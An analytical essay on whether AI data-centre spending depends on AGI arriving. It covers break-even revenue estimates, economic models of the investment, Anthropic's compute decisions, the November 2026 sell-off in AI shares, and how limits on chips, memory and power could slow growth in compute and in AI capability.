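The investor David Cahn, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, claims that only AGI would justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. He wrote this after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when companies were discussing data centres that would draw 100 or 250 gigawatts. He made a partial exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which seemed to be aiming for wider use of existing AI. But he thought AGI was the only goal that could explain spending by Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave.

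Cahn's argument touches on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The spending will pay off only if AGI arrives.
- The companies are spending because they believe AGI will arrive.
- The spending makes AGI likely.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A company might buy chips because it expects AGI, never get it, and still recover the money by selling coding tools. Cahn accepts the first two but doubts that the spending makes AGI likely.

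### How much revenue the spending requires

Suppose companies spend $725 billion in one year, slightly less than the five-company forecast for 2026. The equipment lasts five years, investors require a return of 10% a year, and 60% of revenue is left after running costs such as electricity and staff. If C is the capex, r the required return, n the equipment's life in years and m the share of revenue left, the yearly revenue needed to break even is

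revenue = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / m.

The equipment has to earn about $191 billion a year after running costs, which takes about $320 billion of revenue. The whole generative AI market was worth almost $200 billion a year in August 2026, so it would have to grow by about 60%. That would take five months if revenue kept tripling annually, and 14 months if it grew by 50% a year.

In the table, the assumptions change one or two at a time. Wachter and Wachter use a four-year life for AI equipment and a required return of 15%.

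| Assumption | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| Original example | $320B |
| Required return of 15% | $360B |
| Required return of 15% and a four-year life | $423B |
| Only 40% of revenue left after running costs | $478B |
| $150B of the capex is not for AI | $253B |
| A third of the capex buys buildings that last 20 years | $260B |

Even the highest figure is only about 2.4 times the current market. Some of the return will also come from outside that market. Meta, for example, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it could recover the cost of its chips by making its adverts more effective.

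The 60% assumption seems reasonable on Anthropic's figures. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. The comparable share would be higher, because the cost of serving customers includes payments for chips, which the example counts separately as capital. But the 66% doesn't subtract what Anthropic pays its researchers.

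Recouping a single year's capex is easier than recouping several years' capex, because each later year adds equipment that also has to earn a return. The next table applies the original assumptions to Wachter and Wachter's capex figures.

| Year of spending | Capex | Revenue needed for that year's equipment | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $226B | $99B | $99B |
| 2025 | $381B | $168B | $267B |
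| 2026 (forecast) | $755B | $332B | $599B |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090B | $479B | $1,078B |

Once all this equipment is running, around 2028, it will have to generate almost $1.1 trillion in revenue a year, or about $810 billion if $150 billion of each year's capex is not for AI. If capex then stayed at its 2027 level, five years' worth of equipment would always be in use, and the required revenue would rise to $2.4 trillion a year.

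The market can reach $1.1 trillion by the summer of 2028 if it triples in the year to August 2027 and doubles in the following year. Those rates would be a marked slowdown and would not require AGI. But if the market grows by 50% a year from August 2026, it won't reach that size until late 2030, when the chips bought in 2024 and 2025 will be worn out or obsolete. The spending of 2024 to 2027 therefore depends on several more years of fast revenue growth, whether or not AGI produces it.

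Cahn was thinking of much larger projects. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs as much as $40 billion. At that price, 100 gigawatts would cost $4 trillion and need revenue of about $1.8 trillion a year, while 250 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion and need $4.4 trillion a year. If AI did knowledge work at half the price of human labour, it would have to take over about 22% of the $40 trillion that Anthropic attributes to knowledge workers to earn $4.4 trillion.

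AI could perhaps do a fifth of all knowledge work without being able to do most of the rest, so Cahn's claim is too strong even for the largest proposals. But it's a reasonable warning about timing. Chips lose their value within about five years, so if AI took twenty years to spread through the economy, the revenue would come too late to pay for them.

A commenter on Cahn's essay argued that AI agents would only need to raise world output by 3% and cut wage costs by 1% to be worth trillions of dollars a year, which would justify spending $1 trillion annually. By the commenter's figures, the gain is almost $4 trillion. However, capex of $1 trillion a year would eventually require $2.2 trillion of revenue, so AI suppliers would have to collect more than half of the gain. They would probably collect less than that, because competition would leave more of the gain with their customers.

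### What the spending implies about productivity

In National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper 35290, Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies will at least break even and work backward to estimate how much more productive AI must have become for that to happen.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Productivity in the AI sector occasionally jumps in what they call a rare boom, and the amount of equipment that companies want rises in proportion. In 2022, the five companies spent $155 billion. If that only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. Wachter and Wachter then find the jump in productivity, m, that would explain the $2,452 billion of capex from 2024 to 2027:

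2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m).

The terms in brackets cover the first year's wear, the expansion to the new level, and three years of wear on the larger stock. By this equation, the spending makes sense if AI-sector productivity has risen to about 2.7 times its old level. If each company plans separately, the required multiple ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for up to two more booms of the same size, each with a 50% chance, in 2029 and 2030.

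| Further booms | Probability | Addition to GDP | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI capex afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441B |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186B |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192B |

The paper's introduction gives about 40% as the addition to GDP in the last case, but its abstract and main results give 58%.

Only the factor of 2.7 comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probabilities to represent maximum uncertainty, so the capex figures aren't evidence that output will rise by 58%. In their model, the spending up to 2027 is worthwhile even without a further boom, which contradicts the claim that it pays off only with AGI. In the model, capex could also fall by 60% from its 2027 level after a successful investment, because companies would have finished expanding and would only be replacing old equipment.

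The result depends on the assumption that managers are right. Wachter and Wachter compare the case where they are wrong to the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, when firms built far more capacity than customers wanted. They point out that the boom appears in investment data but not yet in productivity data, and that if it never does, the investment will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

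### How much a believer would invest

If companies were sure that AGI was near, they might be expected to spend even more than they do. *GATE* (2025) introduces a model from Epoch AI, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, that gives some idea of how much more. In the model, more compute and better algorithms let AI do more of the tasks in the economy, the extra output pays for more compute, and every task can eventually be automated.

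In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the best plan in the model was to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025 alone, about 66 times what the five large companies spent that year. The sum is so large because the world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour. If full automation were worth that much a year, bringing it forward by six months would be worth $25 trillion.

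To make the result more realistic, Potlogea and Ho first assumed that AI companies collect only a small part of the benefits of their research, but this barely changed the initial investment. They then assumed that investors face a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. Together, these changes cut the best initial investment from 24% of world output to around 15%, still roughly 40 times what the five companies spent.

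The gap suggests that investors expect less from AI than the model predicts, but there are other possible explanations. GATE assumes a single planner who tries to make the average household as well off as possible over time. Real companies invest for their own shareholders, who may expect taxes, regulation or competitors to take much of the gain. The model also ignores the need for robots in physical work. Potlogea and Ho aren't sure which explanation matters most, though they think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Epoch AI itself calls a similar result of nearly $20 trillion a year unrealistic and advises against treating the model's outputs as precise predictions.

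GATE is more useful for testing Cahn's idea that capex implies a probability of AGI. If a planner who gives full automation a 50% chance should invest 15% of world output, actual capex of well under 1% might seem to imply a tiny probability, whereas Cahn thought it implied a high one. The conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about how someone who expects AGI would invest.

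### Why Anthropic doesn't buy more compute

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained publicly why someone who expects powerful AI soon might still buy compute cautiously. He thought there was about an even chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and at least a 95% chance within ten. In a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why, then, Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as it could.

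Amodei answered that he was less sure about revenue than about the technology. Trillions of dollars in sales might follow powerful AI within a year or two or take as long as five, because customers need time to adopt it and new medicines need trials and factories. A lab has to reserve data centres one or two years before it uses them.

He then gave an example in which Anthropic's revenue follows the same tenfold trend that Larsen extended and reaches $1 trillion at the end of 2027. The company could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. But if growth were only fivefold, revenue would be $250 billion and Anthropic would go bankrupt. It would also go bankrupt if the forecast growth came a year late.

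This can be sensible even for someone who thinks success is likely. Suppose a lab must order either $300 billion or $1 trillion of compute a year, and each dollar of compute can bring in up to $1.70, roughly Anthropic's ratio in the third quarter. The lab sees a 60% chance that demand will be $1.7 trillion and a 40% chance that it will be $300 billion. The large order would gain $700 billion if demand is high and lose $700 billion if it is low, for an expected profit of $140 billion. The small order would earn $210 billion if demand is high and break even if it is low, for an expected profit of $126 billion. The large order is slightly better on average, but it has a 40% chance of destroying the company.

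Patel objected that even if no one else wanted a country of geniuses, a lab that had one could use it to start companies or do more AI research. Amodei replied that each extra dollar of research spending brings a smaller gain, and that nobody could manufacture $10 trillion of compute by 2027 anyway. Patel also suggested that Amodei's caution would suit someone who thought AI would take ten years to produce trillions of dollars of value. Amodei rejected that view and said he found it hard to see how revenue could fail to reach trillions before 2030.

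Amodei's explanation is coherent, but it means Anthropic's purchases are weak evidence of when he expects AGI. A lab that expects AGI in two years and slow adoption might order the same amount as one that expects AGI in ten years.

Anthropic has since made much larger commitments. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, about a quarter more than its October run rate. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that, according to an earlier prospectus, Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of its planned compute spending whether or not it used the capacity. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

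These deals require growth, but far less than AGI might bring. $103 billion will be about half of Anthropic's 2028 revenue if the company meets its target. Even so, hopes of much more powerful AI affect its strategy. thezvi interprets the company's prospectus to mean that its core plan is for AI to improve itself, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

### Competition as a motive

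Fear of rivals can make companies spend heavily even if they doubt that AGI is near. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute was much better than $300 billion, Patel said it was, if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes most of the market. Each firm invests as if it might win, so together they spend more than they would if they cooperated. For example, if five companies each build enough data centres to serve 30% of future demand, they will have built 50% more than needed. All five could do this with a realistic view of total demand and without expecting AGI.

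Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Serving them cost $2.4 billion and brought in $16.3 billion. Most of the rest of the budget went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic could have made a large profit by stopping its research, but probably not for long, since customers would have moved to better models. Research spending on this scale is therefore consistent with a belief in AGI, but also with a need to keep up with competitors.

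### Whether the spending makes AGI more likely

More compute lets researchers train larger models and run more experiments, which should make AGI more likely if current methods can lead to it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. But data centres used to serve customers bring AGI closer only indirectly.

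Cahn thinks the rush to build could make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years. Large salaries draw students away from PhD programmes, companies reward work that pays off within one to three years, and money goes mainly to scaling up language models. If AGI needs a different scientific idea, fewer people will be looking for that idea.

This would matter if the missing idea were likely to come from slow, unfashionable research. But Cahn's argument relied partly on his impression that progress had tapered off, and METR later found that progress had sped up at Anthropic. That makes it harder to argue that the money is going to an approach that has stopped working, though it doesn't show that current methods will lead to AGI.

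### What share prices showed in November 2026

In November, investors became much less willing to fund this spending. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described a "wipeout" on November 5 among companies tied to AI data centres. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% in its worst day since April 2025, and Nvidia lost almost $450 billion in market value, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026). Shares in the chipmaker AMD fell by over 10% that day, even though it had just reported that its data-centre sales had more than doubled.

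The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was at one point more than 11% below its record high. By November 30 it had recovered to about 6% below, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). ANI's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the S&P 500 lost 3.1% over the month and the Nasdaq lost 3.8%. The S&P 500 was still 7.3% higher than at the start of the year.

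Some companies did much worse than these averages. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *黃仁勳復職也沒用？* (2026), reported late in the month that Nvidia had fallen more than 25% since the start of November, the memory maker Sandisk almost half, and the data-centre company Nebius 45%. Amazon and Meta were roughly flat, and Alphabet was down only 2.4%.

Journalists and analysts gave several reasons for the fall in share prices. Borrowing had become expensive, Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterm elections and might restrict AI, and investors had long worried that AI profits would be too small. Hedge funds that had bought shares with borrowed money also had to sell as prices fell. None of these reasons involved a new discovery about how close AI is to AGI.

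A share price depends on expected profits and on the return investors require. If a company's profit is D, the required return is r and profits grow at a rate g, a simple estimate of its value is D / (r − g). With a profit of $1 billion and growth of 5%, the company is worth about $33 billion if investors require 8%, and $25 billion if they require 9%. Its value can therefore fall by a quarter without any change in expectations about AI.

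But interest rates probably don't explain the whole fall. 聯合新聞網 reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds had dropped half a percentage point from its October high as investors sought safety. Investors seem to have become more pessimistic, or less certain, about the profits of chipmakers and data-centre builders.

Lower expected profits for chipmakers are still weak evidence about AGI. If new rules delayed data centres by two years, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and its shares would fall, but AGI might arrive only slightly later. If AGI came on time but competition kept prices low, its suppliers might never earn the profits investors had hoped for. If researchers found a way to build AGI with far fewer chips, Nvidia's shares could fall because AGI had become more likely.

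Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day AP reported Amodei's statement that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. Other AI shares rose too, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. But if investors valued Anthropic mainly for its chance of reaching AGI first, the delay should have made its shares less attractive.

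Falling share prices can also slow spending. Companies such as Nebius and CoreWeave need outside money to build data centres, and when their share prices fall, they have to sell a larger stake in the business to raise the same amount. Amazon and Alphabet can pay for much more of their building from existing profits. A long fall in share prices would therefore slow the companies that rely on outside money well before it slowed Amazon and Alphabet, even if investors' pessimism about AI turned out to be wrong.

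## Why compute growth may slow, and what that does to capability

Compute growth may slow even if investors stay willing to pay, because larger projects take longer to build and the factories that make chips, memory and power equipment can only expand so fast. How much this would slow AI progress depends on how closely capability follows compute.

### Longer lead times

A project's lead time is the time from the first plan to the finished product. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to this lead time, because each new scale requires something that takes longer to obtain.

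| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30M | About 0 | Google Cloud accepts reservations a few days ahead |
| Its own chips | $30M to $1B | About 6 months | Meta's purchase of 10,000 chips took 6 months |
| A data centre | $3B | 1 to 2 years | xAI built Colossus in only 122 days |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10B to $30B | 2 to 3 years | Crusoe's site in Abilene, Texas, needs 2 years |
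| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30B | 2 years | The machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300B | 4 to 5 years | TSMC's Arizona factory takes about 3 years to build, plus permits |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion in compute at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold one, see what it earns and then decide whether to expand further. The longer each project takes, the longer they wait between decisions.

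OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to around 2035. The delays accumulate because each 2.2-fold step adds about a third of a year to the lead time. If the first step takes one year, the second takes 1.3 years and the sixth takes 2.7, so the whole expansion takes about nine years instead of five.

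The estimate applies to a lab's total stock of compute. Epoch AI thought labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of that stock for training. It also said lead times might grow only half as fast as it expected, since builders can apply for permits before they have funding and a determined company can build quickly, as Colossus showed. Investors might also learn to predict returns without waiting for a finished product. But the estimate left out some possible delays, such as the time needed to train enough construction workers.

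So far, OpenAI's spending growth has sped up. Its spending rose 2.2-fold, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 total. Another 2.2-fold increase from mid-2025 would have given only about $29 billion. These figures measure spending, so they aren't comparable with the fourfold yearly growth in OpenAI's computing power.

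This is evidence against an early slowdown but only weak evidence against the lead-time argument. Much of the capacity OpenAI added in 2026 came from projects that began around 2024, when they were smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic could also grow by renting a larger share of the world's existing chips, which takes much less time than building new factories.

The two companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute for long. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the working total at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as total chip production. Continued fourfold growth would then require worldwide AI capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is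 feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because even constant capex would add better chips to the stock for years.

### How long investors can pay for growth

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) argues that funding can't sustain the growth of training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. It compares the systems developers use for their largest training runs.

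| Year | Training system | Calculations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10^18 | – |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4B to $5B |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22B to $28B |
| 2028 (extrapolated) | – | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140B |
| 2030 (extrapolated) | – | – | $770B |

The computing power of these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026, and their cost grew about 2.35-fold a year from 2024 to 2026. Nesov considered the $140 billion system borderline plausible, but thought the $770 billion one probably couldn't be built unless AI first crossed enough capability thresholds.

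If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would have risen about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

Additional compute might also improve models less, because Nesov expected developers to run out of natural text at around the same time. A model trained in 2028 or 2029, with the efficient design he had in mind, could need 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The datasets developers had disclosed contained about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text around five times with little loss, but that would still be far too little. Training on reasoning problems might make up for the missing text, but in 2025 Nesov couldn't tell whether such training created new abilities or mainly brought out those a model already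 had.

Commenters thought Nesov had made the slowdown too severe, partly because Nvidia's large profit margins could shrink, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov replied that removing every avoidable margin would cut costs by at most 60%, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter used the number of chips that factories could make to estimate later growth at 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years, still far longer than the first took.

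The timing of Nesov's slowdown depends on revenue, which has grown quickly since he wrote. Assuming a 10% return, a five-year life and 60% of revenue left after running costs, a $140 billion system would need to bring in about $62 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate already exceeds that. A $770 billion system would need about $340 billion a year, more than the roughly $280 billion OpenAI projects for 2030. A lab would also have to pay for its other compute. Nesov's argument still looks strong for 2030 but weaker for 2028.

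Smaller data-centre companies could run short of money much sooner. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*, which relays a Financial Times investigation from October 2026, describes rising borrowing costs and a weak debt market. CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in one week, and the data-centre builders SB Energy and Firmus delayed or shelved their share sales. Some contracts let customers leave if the builder finishes late, so construction delays can also cause financial problems.

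### Chipmaking machines and memory

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to make 30% more in 2027 and was looking into a further 30% increase in 2028, which would bring the yearly total to about 110.

By October, ASML expected to fall short of demand in both years. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that ASML was considering perhaps a dozen more machines for 2028, but the first part of its new site won't open until 2029. Customers wait more than a year between order and delivery, according to Jacob's *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML takes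 22 weeks to assemble and test a machine and hopes to cut this to 15 or 16.

AI compute can still grow much faster than 30% a year. New machines add to those already running, and each generation of chips does more calculations. Chipmakers can also switch capacity from phones and other products to AI. One of Nesov's commenters estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. If AI started at 10%, and AI chip production doubled each year while total capacity grew by 20%, AI would need all of the capacity after about four and a half years. Its growth would then drop sharply. TSMC said in July 2026 that it didn't expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, so a lack of EUV machines seems more likely to matter near the end of the decade than in 2027.

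Memory is already scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. The Korean manufacturer SK Hynix reports that long-term agreements cover over half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). According to CNews (*Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет*, 2026), Samsung has sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM.

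Samsung and SK Hynix are spending more on factories, but Wang (2026) explains in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* that increasingly complex manufacturing limits how quickly they can add capacity. Samsung says later generations of HBM will need larger chips with more layers, so a factory of the same size will produce fewer of them. SK Hynix also blames how long it takes to build new plants, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*.

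Memory makers benefit when investors believe that a shortage will last, so their forecasts for 2030 deserve some suspicion. Their current profits are better evidence of a shortage. SK Hynix kept about 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, which would be very unlikely if customers could easily buy memory elsewhere. Yet its shares had fallen by just over half from their peak that year, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If spending did slow, the shortage could end early even without new factories.

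### Power and buildings

Many data-centre owners want to generate their own electricity from gas. Fakti's *The AI Boom Has Caused a Global Turbine Shortage*, drawing on reports by Bloomberg and Reuters from November 2026, puts worldwide orders for gas turbines at over 100 gigawatts, while factories can make only 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. In the United States, the average wait for a new turbine has reached six years. The investment bank Jefferies expects demand of 129 gigawatts in 2028 and production capacity of about 87 gigawatts.

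The price of turbines won't stop AI companies from buying them, because a new one costs up to $2.5 billion per gigawatt, about 6% of the $40 billion that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost. AI companies can therefore pay more than most other buyers. Some buy used turbines, and Crusoe has ordered 13 turbines based on aircraft engines, with a combined capacity of 650 megawatts. These substitutes ease the limit on turbine supply, though they probably can't provide tens of gigawatts a year.

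The United States may have enough electricity overall, but *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the problem is getting it to where it is needed. New transmission lines and grid connections can take years, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Better connections could relieve this kind of shortage faster than new power stations would. Gillett also cites a projection that AI will need 100 gigawatts worldwide in 2030 if it keeps growing at its 2025 rate.

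Some headlines make the shortage look worse than it is. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* relies on a report by the insurance broker Howden, which found that data centres' demand for power had grown by 19% a year since 2000, while the grid had grown by 2% a year. The "10x" is roughly the ratio of those growth rates, not of demand to supply. Data centres accounted for about 5% of the grid in 2025. At the same growth rates, their share would reach about 11% in 2030.

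Builders will probably cancel or delay a large part of what they have announced. Hindustan Times reports that at least 47 large US projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and that Bernstein analysts considered only 35% of planned US capacity credible. Goldman Sachs estimates that half of planned capacity may arrive in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*. If a company planned to triple its capacity in a year and completed half of the addition, its capacity would double; at 35%, it would grow 1.7-fold. Forecasters who already expect many announced projects to fail would double-count these cancellations if they subtracted them again.

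### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect capability. It uses METR's time horizon at 50% reliability, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute for research and development also seems to have grown at a steady rate over that period.

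Their model starts with the idea that time horizon depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C),

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A measures how efficient algorithms are, and F is a function that the model doesn't specify in advance. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute used for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The positive number β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and the positive number λ describes how much extra experiments help. If experiment compute (E) stopped growing, algorithms (A) would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate.

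If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the two equations give

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute,

where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute with unchanged algorithms. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so a change from quadrupling each year to doubling each year halves the rate. Since time horizon and compute both grew steadily in the past, γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

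Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. The table applies these values to two rates of compute growth.

| Each year | Compute quadruples | Compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in algorithms | 3.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Growth in effective compute | 15-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Growth in time horizon | 3.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Time for the horizon to double | About 7 months | About 14 months |

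Slower compute growth makes the next model smaller than it would have been, and it means researchers can run fewer experiments to improve the model after that.

### The evidence from Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their time horizons should come mostly from training compute. If the theory is right, a plot of the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of compute should be a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

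The 30 data points, spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute, fit this pattern well. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for each combination of model family and benchmark. The trend levelled off for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which uses compute less efficiently at larger sizes. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

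However, the researchers estimated the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. They don't consider the result decisive. Two model families are too few to show whether the slope will stay the same for much larger models, and some levelling off remained after the adjustment.

### Why the delay can reach seven years

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. These projections imply that OpenAI's computing power will grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. With that slowdown, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as simply extrapolating the past trend suggests. The slowdown would delay 80% reliability on one-month tasks by seven years.

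A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them comes after it starts. Suppose that at the start of 2028 the growth rate fell to 30% of its old level, roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing and only chips improved. A milestone that was one year away on the old trend would then be 3.3 years away, a delay of 2.3 years. One that was three years away would be ten years away, a delay of seven.

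If larger models gain less from each increase in compute, the delays get longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the levelling off in their data, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. The exact dates are therefore unreliable. The forecast also assumes that OpenAI follows a spending plan from 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative.

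They expect slower compute growth to affect algorithmic progress within months. One of Nesov's commenters expected a longer lag. He thought that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until about 2031 or 2032, because developers would still be learning to use the compute they had. Such a lag would only delay the effect on capability.

### Progress from software alone

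In the main model, only experiment compute limits how quickly algorithms improve, so adding researchers, human or AI, wouldn't help. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and say their forecast holds only until such a process begins.

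They also tried a version in which the number of human researchers matters. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, provided OpenAI's staff keeps growing about 1.6-fold a year. This makes the main result look robust, but it doesn't cover the more important case, in which AI adds far more research labour than new employees could.

Their estimates imply that if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep the time horizon growing at its old rate. AI might achieve that for a year or two, but it would have to multiply the labour again every year, and a shortage of experiments would probably reduce the benefit. AI research labour could therefore plausibly offset a brief slowdown in compute growth, but offsetting a long one would require either much faster automation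 or a way to learn more from each experiment.

Horizons measured since the forecast have been longer than even its simple trend implied. If a one-month task takes about 167 working hours and AI can do one in 2029, a seven-month doubling time implies a 16-hour horizon in 2027. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026, about a year earlier.

This doesn't test the predicted slowdown, because OpenAI's compute growth isn't projected to fall until about 2028, but it does raise doubts about the strict link between the two growth rates. Anthropic's compute may have grown faster than OpenAI's, which could explain part of the difference. But METR thinks AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, rather than faster compute growth, so research labour seems to matter more than the main model allows. Compute could still become the tighter limit once its growth slows.

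### Compute growth in a world without AGI

In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project estimates that compute for experiments now grows about threefold a year and assumes that, without AGI, this growth will slow to about twofold a year by 2030. It also expects growth in human research labour to slow from about twofold to 1.5-fold a year.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute growth slowed and nothing else changed, time-horizon growth would fall to 63% of its old rate, and the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to 11. The AI Futures Project, which accounts for labour as well as compute, estimates that ten times as much experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5, and that a hundred times as much human labour would multiply it by perhaps three. On these figures, annual growth in research effort falls from about 1.8-fold to 1.45-fold, or to 62% of its old rate.

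The two results are almost identical, but this is partly a coincidence, because the AI Futures Project assumes that human labour slows down too. Its full model also includes AI labour, which can offset some of the loss, so the project is more optimistic than Whitfill and colleagues about progress during a compute slowdown. It still regards experiments as a serious limit, and in its full model coding labour alone can multiply research effort by no more than about 15, however much of that labour AI supplies.

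The assumption of twofold growth applies only to futures without AGI. If AI automated much of the economy in 2029, revenue could pay for far more chips, and robots might eventually help build the factories.

A slowdown in compute growth matters less for early AGI dates. Suppose the growth rate falls evenly from threefold a year at the start of 2026 to twofold at the start of 2030 and stays there. In May 2028, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, experiment compute would be only about a quarter below where continued threefold growth would have put it. By the start of 2035, it would be about a seventeenth of that level. Someone who expects AGI before 2030 can therefore accept this slowdown and barely change their forecast, while someone who expects it in the late 2030s has to decide how much progress will be possible with far less compute.

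## Whether a slowdown is compatible with AGI

Someone who expects compute growth to slow around 2030 can still expect AGI. Whether the two expectations conflict depends on what slows, when it slows, and whether the AGI hypothesis includes a date.

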